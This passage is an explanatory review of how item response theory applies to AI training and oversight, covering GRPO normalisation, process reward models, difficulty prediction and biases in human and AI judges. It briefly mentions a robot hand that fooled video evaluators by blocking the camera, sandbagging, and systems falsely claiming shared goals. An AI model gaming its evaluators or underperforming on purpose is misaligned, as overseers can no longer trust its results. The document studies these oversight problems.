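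The resulting reward model scored 59.1 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a solution and combines accuracy on correct and flawed solutions into one score. The model it started from scored 19.9, but it had not been trained for this task. A fairer comparison is between two reward models that also learned from a stronger model's labels. The one trained with corrected helper labels scored 60.8, and the one trained with uncorrected labels scored 52.5.

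Xie and colleagues correct the two kinds of error separately. For errors from able helpers, a second language model checks each successful continuation and disregards it if it repaired the step being judged. For errors from weak helpers, the trained reward model scores the steps again, and its scores replace any labels that differ sharply from them. The ProcessBench score rose from 30.4 with uncorrected labels to 44.3 after the first correction and 57.4 after both.

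Neither method solved the weak-helper problem on the hardest material. The table shows ProcessBench results on olympiad problems for four reward models built on 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics models:

| Labels used in training | Correct solutions accepted | First mistake found in flawed solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 87% | 36% |
| Ding and colleagues, corrected | 48% | 44% |
| Xie and colleagues, uncorrected | 60% | 13% |
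| Xie and colleagues, after both corrections | 61% | 36% |

Xie and colleagues' corrections nearly tripled the share of mistakes found but hardly changed the share of correct solutions accepted. Helpers may have failed to continue from many correct steps in hard problems, which would help explain the low acceptance rates, though the training sets also differ in other ways. Ding and colleagues conclude that labels are best when the helper's ability matches the problem's difficulty, as in adaptive testing.

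Each group used its reward model to pick the best of eight answers rather than to train a system. The gain over taking the most common answer was small, from 68.7% to 70.1% for Ding and colleagues and from 75.8% to 75.9% for Xie and colleagues.

### The system's own average as a baseline

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular training method introduced in 2024, needs no helper. The system makes a group of attempts at the same item, often eight, and each attempt gets

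advantage = reward − average reward of the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of the eight attempts pass, each pass has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25.

The average reward across a system's attempts at an item estimates its pass rate, which in the Rasch model depends on ability minus difficulty. Two passes in eight put the system about 1.1 logits below the item. It may be a weak system on an ordinary item or a strong system on a very hard one, but the developer doesn't need to know which. Ability and difficulty are the same for all eight attempts, so neither can explain why one passed and another failed. Subtracting the average leaves the differences between attempts, which training should act on.

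This is the strongest argument that a developer need not estimate ability on its own scale. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove a version of it in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, showing that with enough data, GRPO does as well as an ideal method that knows the system's true expected reward, and no method in a broad class does better.

With only eight attempts, however, the average is noisy. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network called a critic to predict the reward, which amounts to predicting ability minus difficulty in advance. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) describes the choice as a trade-off:

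mean squared error = bias² + variance / number of attempts in the batch

A critic can reduce the variance, but its mistakes add a bias that larger batches don't remove. A critic can therefore be the better choice for small batches, and the group average for large ones. GRPO also gives every step of an attempt the same advantage, regardless of how much each step contributed to the result.

A more technical objection is that each attempt's own reward is part of the average it is compared with. *Le Critique* (2026) shows that this only multiplies every advantage by a constant (7/8 for a group of eight). The developer can cancel this scaling with slightly larger training steps.

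### Dividing by the standard deviation

The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With p as the group's pass rate, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, give the result as

advantage of a pass = √((1 − p) / p)

advantage of a failure = −√(p / (1 − p))

The last two columns of the table give the size of the item's whole update, compared with an item on which half the attempts pass:

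| Pass rate | A pass earns | A failure earns | Whole update, with division | Whole update, without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 66% | 44% |
| 1/2 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 7/8 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 66% | 44% |

The same correct answer to the same item earns a reward of 2.65 when the system passes one time in eight, but only 0.38 once its ability has risen by 3.9 logits and it passes seven times in eight. The reward depends on how unusual a pass was for the system at the time, so it does not measure the answer's quality.

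*What Broke & Why* (2026) calls this a difficulty bias and recommends dropping the division. Its claim that the method puts the most emphasis on items that almost always pass or almost always fail, and very little on evenly split ones, is true of the rare pass or failure but not of the item as a whole. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that the whole update is proportional to the standard deviation with division, and to its square without. The last two columns follow from this if right and wrong answers differ equally on every item. Evenly split items get the largest update either way, but division narrows the gap between them and other items.

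Division also changes the training objective, which would otherwise be the average pass rate. Bay and Yearick show that with large groups, the objective becomes the average of 2 arcsin(√p), where p is the pass rate. On this scale, an improvement from 5% to 6% counts about 2.2 times as much as one from 50% to 51%. On the logit scale it would count about 4.8 times as much, so division is a compromise between raising pass rates and raising ability in logits.

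Researchers disagree about whether this is a defect. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a given amount of noise in the rewards, division makes the update less accurate on items where the rewards vary little. This could matter when the checker makes mistakes. If a system can't do an item at all but the checker wrongly accepts one of its eight attempts, that attempt earns 2.65, the maximum in a group of eight.

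Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend the division because it adjusts the step size. When nearly all attempts at an item get the same result, the pass rate changes more smoothly as training adjusts the model, so a longer step is safe. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on school mathematics, division was ahead by about 3 percentage points on easy items and 7 on hard ones after 300 steps, though the gap later narrowed. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of the items, division made no clear difference.

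Bay and Yearick call dividing by the standard deviation a modelling choice. In their simulation of 6,000 items, the hardest quarter reached an average pass rate of 99% with division and 88% without. But the simulation treated learning on each item separately, so progress on one could not help or harm another. Some of the gap may also come from faster learning, because the standard deviation never exceeds 0.5 and dividing by it makes every update at least twice as large.

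The disagreement is partly about goals. If a developer wants the highest average pass rate on a fixed set of items, division optimizes for something slightly different. A developer who cares most about hard items may welcome the extra weight division gives them. Experiments by Ge, Liang and colleagues suggest that division helps most when the system's pass rate varies widely across items.

### Is the baseline biased?

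If all the attempts in a group pass, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the system learns nothing from the problem. Bay and Yearick used Llama-3.1-8B's known pass rates on 215,608 mathematics problems to calculate that this would happen in 44% of groups of eight attempts.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, point out that the remaining groups are unrepresentative. If the true pass rate on an item is 12.5%, all eight attempts fail 34% of the time, and the average pass rate in the other groups is 19%. The baseline in those groups is therefore too high on hard items and, by the same reasoning, too low on easy ones. They conclude that systems learn too little from their correct answers to hard items.

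That conclusion doesn't follow from the calculation. A silent group adds nothing to the update, so discarding it doesn't change the total over all groups. Yang and colleagues themselves state that the baseline is unbiased when all groups count. A pass on this item earns about 0.77 on average, rather than the 0.875 that the true pass rate would give, but that shortfall is the same harmless factor of 7/8 as before.

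A developer who keeps replacing silent groups until none remain in the batch gives hard items more weight. An item with a 12.5% pass rate has an average update about 1.5 times its usual size when its group is not silent.

Yang and colleagues' proposed remedy still improved results. It strengthens the reward for passing hard items and the penalty for failing easy ones, and weakens the reward for passing easy items and the penalty for failing hard ones. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.5% to 48.7% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 49.6% to 52.5% for an 8-billion-parameter one. The improvement may come from this change of emphasis rather than from correcting a bias.

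### A better system or an easier batch?

Yang and colleagues decide which items are hard by comparing each group's pass rate with a running estimate of the system's "capability". This estimate averages the pass rates in recent batches, so it mixes ability with difficulty.

A batch that is one logit easier raises the running estimate as much as a one-logit gain in ability would, even though the system has not improved.

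Confusing ability with difficulty does little harm if the developer draws items at random, because large batches then have similar average difficulty. It is a serious problem if the developer supplies harder items as the system improves. The estimated capability can then stay flat, like the raw score on an adaptive test, even as the system's ability rises.

The developer can separate ability from difficulty by estimating difficulty from other systems' results. Alternatively, the developer can keep some items out of training and test the system on them at intervals.

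Tracking the system's capability added only a little in this experiment. Average accuracy was 46.5% with ordinary GRPO, between 47.8% and 48.1% with a fixed threshold between hard and easy items, depending on the threshold, and 48.7% with the running estimate of capability. A fixed threshold therefore achieved more than half of the improvement without any estimate of capability.

### Choosing items near the system's level

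In GRPO, an item's pass rate becomes known only after the system has attempted it, which is too late to avoid wasting those attempts. If the system passes an item 1% of the time, eight attempts have only an 8% chance of including a pass. Zhou, Lu and colleagues saw the effects in training, where the system soon mastered easy items and stopped learning from them, but improved slowly on hard ones because it rarely found a correct answer.

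Zhou, Lu and colleagues' method, CoDaPO, scores each item by its failure rate and by how confident the system was in its attempts, then gives high-scoring items more weight and more attempts. With CoDaPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 30.6% to 71.5% on a mathematics benchmark, but that gain is over the untrained model, so it includes the ordinary benefits of reinforcement learning. They also report that CoDaPO beat existing training methods across twelve benchmarks. Ge, Liang and colleagues tried a simpler rule, choosing items in proportion to the standard deviation of their recent rewards. This rule kept a small lead even in the 7-billion-parameter experiment where division made no difference.

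Both methods depend on pass rates from the system's own attempts. These go out of date as the system improves, and a new item has none. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) instead fits the Rasch model to the results of many AI agents and uses the difficulties to train a predictor for tasks that no agent has attempted. With such predictions and an estimate of the system's ability, a developer can choose items in advance. For a system of ability 1, the choice might look like this:

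| Predicted difficulty | Expected pass rate | Chance that eight attempts teach nothing |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 98% | 86% |
| 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 5 | 2% | 86% |

The developer would choose the second item now and the third once the system's ability approaches 5. They would not need to measure the third item again before then, provided the difficulty values remain valid as the system changes.

The estimates could also guide how many attempts to make on each item. Bay and Yearick calculate that reaching 95% of the update size of a very large group takes 11 attempts when the pass rate is 50%, but 69 when it is 5%. A fixed group size therefore uses more attempts than necessary on some items and too few on others.

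In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, the fitted Rasch model gave successful attempts a higher predicted chance of success than failed ones in 93.7% of comparisons. The model was fitted to those same results, so the figure doesn't show how well the method predicts new tasks. The paper also warns that estimated difficulty can reflect unrelated problems, such as an overly strict checker. Suppose an item's checker randomly rejects half of all correct answers. A strong system's pass rate will stay near 50%, so the item will look ideal for training even though the system has nothing left to learn from it.

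### Difficulty inside the reward

Some questions have no single correct answer, so developers use a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge checks one by one. The usual reward adds up the points for the criteria met. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) instead treats each criterion as a test question and each answer as a test taker. A network uses each criterion's text to predict its difficulty and its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates better answers from worse ones. The reward is the estimate of the answer's quality that best explains which criteria it met.

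The Rasch model gives two answers the same quality whenever they meet the same number of criteria. Yazdani and colleagues therefore replaced its logistic curve with one based on the bell curve, so that quality also depends on which criteria an answer meets. With equal discriminations, this separated 83% of the tied pairs in a medical dataset and 39% in a science dataset.

When a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained with each kind of reward, the new reward raised the average share of criteria met across four datasets by 1.7 percentage points. On hard and very hard criteria in the medical and science datasets, the gain was 2.8 to 5.6 points. The developer can also use the difficulty estimates to check only the most informative criteria. Training with half the usual number of checks scored within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with all the checks. Each version had only one training run, so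 the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The method assumes that all the criteria in a rubric reflect one underlying quality. It also assumes that quality centres on 0 throughout training, even as it adjusts the difficulties to new results. So if the system improves, the criteria will tend to look easier instead of the answers looking better. This doesn't harm the rewards, which depend on comparing answers to the same prompt from the same version of the system. But a developer who wanted to measure progress from month to month would need to hold the difficulties fixed.

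## How well do people and AI judges estimate ability, and does the estimate bias them?

Most overseers form an impression of a system's ability by watching it do a few tasks, not by fitting a statistical model. They then use that impression when they judge its next answer. The impression may be wrong, and even an accurate one can distort their judgment of the answer.

### What people expect of an AI

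In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) built what appears to be the first item response model of people's beliefs about an AI. In their study, 203 online workers took 16 quizzes of 12 trivia questions each, on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each quiz, they estimated their own score and their partner's, who was either another person or a language model. On each topic, the researchers chose language models that were about as accurate as the human partners, so any difference between the estimates for the two had to come from people's beliefs about AI.

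A third of the participants never learned the real scores. On average, they rated the AI 3.0 points out of 12 above themselves, but rated another person only 0.8 points above. The rest saw the real scores after each quiz. They adjusted their estimates over the first four to six quizzes and changed them little after that. By the end, they still rated the more accurate AIs about 0.6 points above equally accurate people, which is five percentage points, or about 0.2 logits for a partner who gets half the questions right. Feedback therefore seems to remove most, but not all, of the error.

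In the model, the score a participant predicts depends on perceived ability minus perceived difficulty. A version with a separate ability for each topic predicted participants' later estimates better than a version with a single ability, so people noticed strengths and weaknesses. But they expected an AI's ability to vary much less across topics than a person's, although the real scores varied about equally. As a result, they overestimated the AI on its worst topics and underestimated it on its best.

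People also seem to judge difficulty differently for an AI. When they predicted another person's score, the best-fitting model assumed that they used their own sense of how hard the questions were and adjusted only for ability. When they predicted an AI's score, a model in which they estimated difficulty separately fit slightly better. This is reasonable because, as described earlier, how hard a question is for people only weakly matches how hard it is for an AI. The AIs in the experiment were far weaker than current ones, and people may expect computers to be especially good at trivia.

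People can also underestimate AI. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a 2015 experiment in which people turned against a forecasting algorithm after seeing it perform, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), 373 people could depart from an AI's deception scores. Those who thought they were better than the AI at spotting deception departed further (a correlation of 0.34). The correlation doesn't show which came first, since people who often overrule an AI may conclude that they are better than it.

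*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) had people predict an AI's choices about gambles, delayed payments and sharing money. They overestimated how closely its choices would match their own. Compared with when they predicted other people's choices, this tendency was 10% to 24% stronger for gambles and 25% to 37% weaker for sharing money. It was not significantly weaker among people with more experience with AI. An overseer who knows how able a system is may therefore still be wrong about what it tends to do.

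### What one answer suggests about the next

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise from a single answer. A participant estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 examples, using questions from 79 tasks.

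Most random pairs of questions did not change people's minds, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which ones would. On new examples, BERT scored a pair that changed people's minds higher than one that did not in 81% of comparisons. A method that used only whether the first answer was right did so in 60%.

According to BERT's predictions, people had a 46% chance of revising their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. In one example, a wrong answer to an easy question about colour changed what people expected on a hard chemistry question, but a right answer hardly affected it. The Rasch model also implies that a wrong answer to an easy question should change the estimate more than a right one, because able and weak systems will both usually get it right, while a wrong answer suggests a weak system.

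This reasoning fails when a system's strengths don't follow the human pattern. When Llama-2 70B correctly tracked soccer players who swapped positions, people's expectations rose for a nearly identical question, but the model got that question wrong.

Such mistakes can make a better system less useful. Vafa and colleagues describe one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. If users recognise the first model's limits, they will ask it only arithmetic questions and get no wrong answers. If they assume the second can do all mathematics and ask it equal numbers of questions in the three subjects, a third of its answers will be wrong, although it is at least as good as the first on every question.

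Vafa and colleagues then used BERT to simulate people's beliefs about eight real models, and scored how well those beliefs matched the models' answers. When both kinds of mistake mattered equally, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. When a wrong answer was so harmful that users would want 99% confidence, GPT-4 had the worst, 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca 7B had the best, 0.392. The researchers conclude that larger models can create false confidence, but a difference of 0.013 on 500 sampled pairs is weak evidence for ranking Alpaca above GPT-4. There is clearer evidence that the simulated users were overconfident about all eight models. With wrong answers weighted this heavily, the score is close to the average probability users gave to a model being wrong on the questions it got wrong. Users therefore gave each model roughly a 60% chance of being right on those questions.

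### Can an AI judge tell how hard a task is?

An overseer that misjudges difficulty will misjudge ability by the same amount. A system of ability 2 fails three consecutive items of difficulty 3 39% of the time. An AI judge that rates those items at difficulty 0 will expect three straight failures only about once in 590 attempts, and may suspect sandbagging.

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked more than 20 language models how hard exam questions were for students. The questions came from a medical licensing exam, an English reading test and two parts of the SAT, a US college admission test. The true difficulties came from real students' results. The average rank correlation between the models' estimates and the true difficulties was only 0.28. GPT-4.1 reached 0.44, but the more capable GPT-5 reached only 0.34. The models' estimates also clustered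 at the easy end of the scale.

Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, found the same problem with newer models. They used 217 reading and writing questions from a college admission test, each rated easy, medium or hard. The table shows how four models classified the hard ones:

| Model | Called easy | Called medium | Called hard |
|---|---|---|---|
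| GPT-3.5-turbo | 20% | 57% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5% | 52% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57% | 38% | 5% |

More reasoning mostly made GPT-5 worse. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, it scored 0.41 with minimal reasoning, 0.20 with medium and 0.22 with high. Both groups of researchers suspect a "curse of knowledge", in which a model that can easily answer a question can't identify what makes it hard for others.

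GPT-5's labels were still informative. Of the 36 questions it called medium, 28 were hard and none were easy, so an overseer who knew this could read its "medium" as "probably hard". Telling GPT-5 to answer as a weak student raised agreement from 0.14 to 0.43 on a larger set of questions. But the instruction probably doesn't make a model perform like a weak student. When Li, Chen and colleagues had models take the exams in that role, the models' accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point.

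In the study by Wang, Jiao and colleagues, ConvBERT, a small model trained on questions of known difficulty, achieved the best agreement, 0.625. This supports training a separate predictor on measured difficulties, as some of the methods described earlier do, rather than asking a capable AI judge to estimate difficulty.

But difficulty for students is often the wrong standard for judging an AI system. For 70% of the medical questions that students found hardest, more than 90% of the language models answered correctly. An AI judge that called those questions easy would be right about their difficulty for AI systems, even though students found them hard.

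Li, Chen and colleagues also checked whether each model gave higher difficulty ratings to the questions it got wrong itself. On average, the models did so in only 56% of comparisons, and GPT-5 did so in 67%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers conclude that models can't predict their own limitations. But the models were rating difficulty for students and had been shown the correct answers. The result shows that these ratings are a poor guide to a model's own failures, but a model asked directly whether it would fail might do better.

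### When evaluators know the system is usually right

The main evidence that a belief about ability can distort oversight comes from experiments by Recchia and colleagues, who told evaluators that a language model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions about medicine, law and the invented language Lojban, both before and after talking with a chatbot. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but the model alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. This suggests that evaluators can lose accuracy by trusting a system too little as well as too much.

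In the experiment, people who only talked to the chatbot moved further toward its answers than the model's record alone could justify, although the conversations may have given them some real evidence. If a person has no view on a two-option question and learns only that a source is right 75% of the time, the log-odds they give the source's answer should rise by ln 3, or 1.10. The log-odds rose by 1.60 among people who only talked to the chatbot, and by 1.07 among people who first read the model's arguments for both options. The second group was more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but its advantage across all questions was not statistically significant.

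In the second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they saw the model's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. The research made them more confident even in the model's wrong answers, although research should, on average, make people less confident in a false answer. Offering some participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not prevent the effect. Recchia and colleagues think that people took anything that supported part of the model's answer as support for the whole. Another possibility is that the online sources were misleading on the same questions that had misled the model.

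The freelancers' average accuracy was 73% to 74%, almost the same as the model's 75%, and their individual scores had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. Another ten people, who did the research without seeing the model's answers, also averaged 73%, but their standard deviation was 12 points. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the model's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but these results suggest that seeing the answer helped the worst researchers and held back the best. Holding back the best may matter more, because an overseer needs evaluators who can do better than the system.

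Hiding the system's answer may not be enough, because an evaluator can often guess it. Recchia and colleagues also worry that evaluators will treat competence as a sign of good intentions. Someone who has watched a system solve hard problems may be too ready to believe its claim to share its developer's goals.

### Labels on identical content

The effect of knowing the author is easier to isolate with AI judges, because researchers can show them the same content under different labels. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten language models each choose sets of 20 story elements from a list of 200, then judge the sets on a 7-point scale. The models wrote no stories, so style couldn't reveal who had chosen a set.

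Judges scored a set 0.43 points higher when it was labelled as their own selection than when it was labelled as another language model's. All ten judges showed this difference. The set's true source had no detectable effect on the scores. Compared with their scores without labels, six judges gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own and lower scores to sets labelled as another model's.

The researchers repeated the test with research proposals scored from 1 to 10. Labeling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 and its novelty score by 0.24 but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12, so the label did more than make the judges more lenient overall.

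Without labels, most judges still gave their own selections higher average scores, but some models had made better selections. The preference disappeared once Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and how harshly each judge scored, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

Labels that name a model can have much larger effects. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude write blog posts on ten topics and choose the best post on each. The table shows how often two of them chose their own posts:

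| Judge | No label | True label | Own posts labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 47% | 60% | 18% (labelled "Gemini") |
| Gemini | 45% | 11% | 51% (labelled "Claude") |

Across the whole experiment, false labels moved these choices by up to 50 percentage points, but moved quality ratings by no more than 12. Choosing the best post can exaggerate a small bias, because a slight change in how a judge sees two similar posts may change which one wins. The experiment used only 30 posts and three judges, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

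Neither experiment gave judges an actual estimate of ability. "Your own selection" doesn't indicate how able the author is, and a model's name brings to mind its whole reputation. The results show that irrelevant information about an author can change a score, but not how a judge would respond to a statement such as "this system passes 88% of tasks like this one".

### Counting ability once

Such a statement is relevant to whether an answer is correct, so an overseer should use it. The 88% corresponds to an ability 2 logits above the item's difficulty, and the judge's verdict then adds further evidence. It is a mistake to let the ability estimate influence the verdict and then add the estimate again, because that counts it twice.

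Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and rejects 68% of wrong ones when it knows nothing about the system. Its acceptance adds 1.09 logits, as in the earlier example. Now suppose the judge knows the ability estimate, correctly combines it with its own reading, and reports that the log-odds are 3.09. If the overseer mistakes this for a fresh opinion and adds the estimate again, the result is far too confident:

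| Calculation | Log-odds | Stated chance that the answer is correct | Stated chance that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability estimate + blind verdict | 2 + 1.09 = 3.09 | 95.6% | 4.4% |
| Ability estimate + opinion that already includes it | 2 + 3.09 = 5.09 | 99.4% | 0.6% |

The overseer in the second row underestimates the risk of error by a factor of seven. The judge did nothing wrong, and its opinion would have been fine as a final answer.

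A belief about ability can also make the judge read less carefully. Suppose that when the judge knows the system is good, it accepts 99% of correct answers but rejects only 40% of wrong ones. An acceptance then adds only 0.50 logits to the log-odds that the answer is correct. An accepted answer has a 92.4% chance of being correct, but an overseer who uses the judge's old error rates will put it at 95.6%. Adding the ability estimate only once does not fix this, because the judge has missed errors it would otherwise have caught.

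The objection to telling the overseer about the system's ability therefore applies most to the person or model who reads the output, and less to using the estimate afterwards.

### A blind verdict first

An overseer can keep the two kinds of evidence apart by dividing the work:

1. Someone who will not judge the output removes the system's name, its past scores and any comments about its ability.
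2. The judge reads the output and records a verdict.
3. An analyst looks up how often this judge, working blind, accepts correct answers and rejects wrong ones from this system.
4. The analyst adds the weight of the verdict to the system's ability minus the item's difficulty.

If the judge changes its verdict after learning who produced the output, the analyst should keep both verdicts, because only the first has known error rates.

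Saraf and colleagues recommend blind evaluation. Chae and colleagues provide some support for it, since self-preference disappeared in their unlabelled test. None of these experiments tested the full procedure, and it has several drawbacks.

Removing a name doesn't always hide the author. In 51% of cases, a simple program could tell which of the ten models had chosen a set of story elements, compared with 10% by chance, even though the sets contained no writing by the models. Ordinary prose reveals much more about who wrote it. Chae and colleagues had another language model rewrite all the research proposals in a uniform style. This could be acceptable for a proposal, but rewriting a proof or a program might introduce a new error or remove the one the judge is supposed to find.

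Hiding which system produced an output also removes a useful warning. A strong system's mistakes tend to be harder to spot, so a judge who knows that the system is strong has a reason to search longer. The overseer could tell judges to search longer on strong systems' outputs without explaining why, but they would soon work out the reason. Searching every output for longer avoids this hint but takes more time overall. Judges may also need information that could reveal which system they are judging. To detect a copied essay, for instance, a judge may need to know which books the system could read.

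How far these drawbacks are worth accepting depends on the judge. In the earlier example of a strong system and a weak judge, an acceptance added only 0.14 logits, so there was little independent evidence to protect. With GPT-5's error rates on the Hard2Verify mathematics benchmark, an acceptance would add about 2.7 logits, and letting a belief about the system's ability weaken that check would be a serious loss.

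If judges cannot be blinded, the overseer can have them read arguments for more than one answer before they decide. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, this reduced how far evaluators moved towards the model's answer by about a third. But they also cite an experiment by Kenton and colleagues (2024), in which a similar method made weak AI judges more accurate when the system was wrong and less accurate when it was right. If the system is nearly always right, the method could make judges less accurate overall.

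### Correcting for what the evaluator believed

Another approach is to correct for the evaluator's beliefs afterward instead of changing them. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré start from a well-known training failure in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only between the camera and the ball, because it looked like a grasp. If the developer knows that the evaluator believed the hand had grasped the ball, the developer can infer from the approval that the evaluator values grasping, and can reward real grasps in training.

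Lang and Forré describe behaviour by its features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. Each feature has a value to the evaluator, which the developer doesn't know. The true value of a behaviour and the feedback it receives are then

true value = sum of (how far each feature is really present × value of that feature)

feedback = sum of (how far the evaluator believes each feature is present × value of that feature)

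The developer uses the feedback to work out the value of each feature, and then uses those values to calculate what the behaviour was really worth. A small example shows when this works:

| What the hand did | What the evaluator believes | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Grasped the ball | It grasped the ball | 1 |
| Stopped in front of the ball | It grasped the ball | 1 |
| Stopped in front of the ball, on an unclear video | Half "grasped", half "in front" | 0.5 |

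The first two rows show that grasping is worth 1. They don't show what stopping in front of the ball is worth, because the evaluator didn't believe that had happened in either row. The developer therefore can't tell from them whether the behaviour in the second row was good or bad. In the third row, half of 1 plus half of the unknown value equals 0.5, so stopping in front of the ball is worth 0 and the approval in the second row was a mistake.

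In general, the developer can recover the true value of every behaviour if the evaluator's beliefs are varied enough. This means that each behaviour's real features can be built by adding and subtracting multiples of the beliefs that the evaluator forms about different observations. Lang and Forré call a belief model that guarantees a unique answer "complete". The evaluator doesn't have to see every behaviour correctly, as the third row shows. But if a feature never affects what the evaluator believes, feedback can't reveal its value unless the developer already knows something about how the values are related.

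The method also assumes that the developer knows which features matter to the evaluator, how far each is actually present, and what the evaluator believes about every observation. The last two assumptions are hard to meet. A developer who could always tell whether the hand had grasped the ball would need the evaluator less, but would still have to learn what the evaluator wanted.

Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly, so they prove that a substitute model works if it is complete and is flexible enough to represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, which might contain the features that people use, or combinations that can stand in for them. However, a model with more features usually needs more varied feedback to determine the value of every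 feature. The work is theoretical, and they leave experiments for the future.

The evaluator's opinion of a system's ability would affect this method through the middle column of the table. Someone who thinks the robot is highly skilled may be more likely to see an unclear video as a successful grasp. The experiment by Kelly and colleagues suggests that such opinions can be measured but change quickly during the first few rounds of feedback, so the developer would have to keep the belief model up to date. If the evaluators later began to work blind, a correction based on their old beliefs would add a new error to their feedback, because they would no longer have the bias it was meant to remove.
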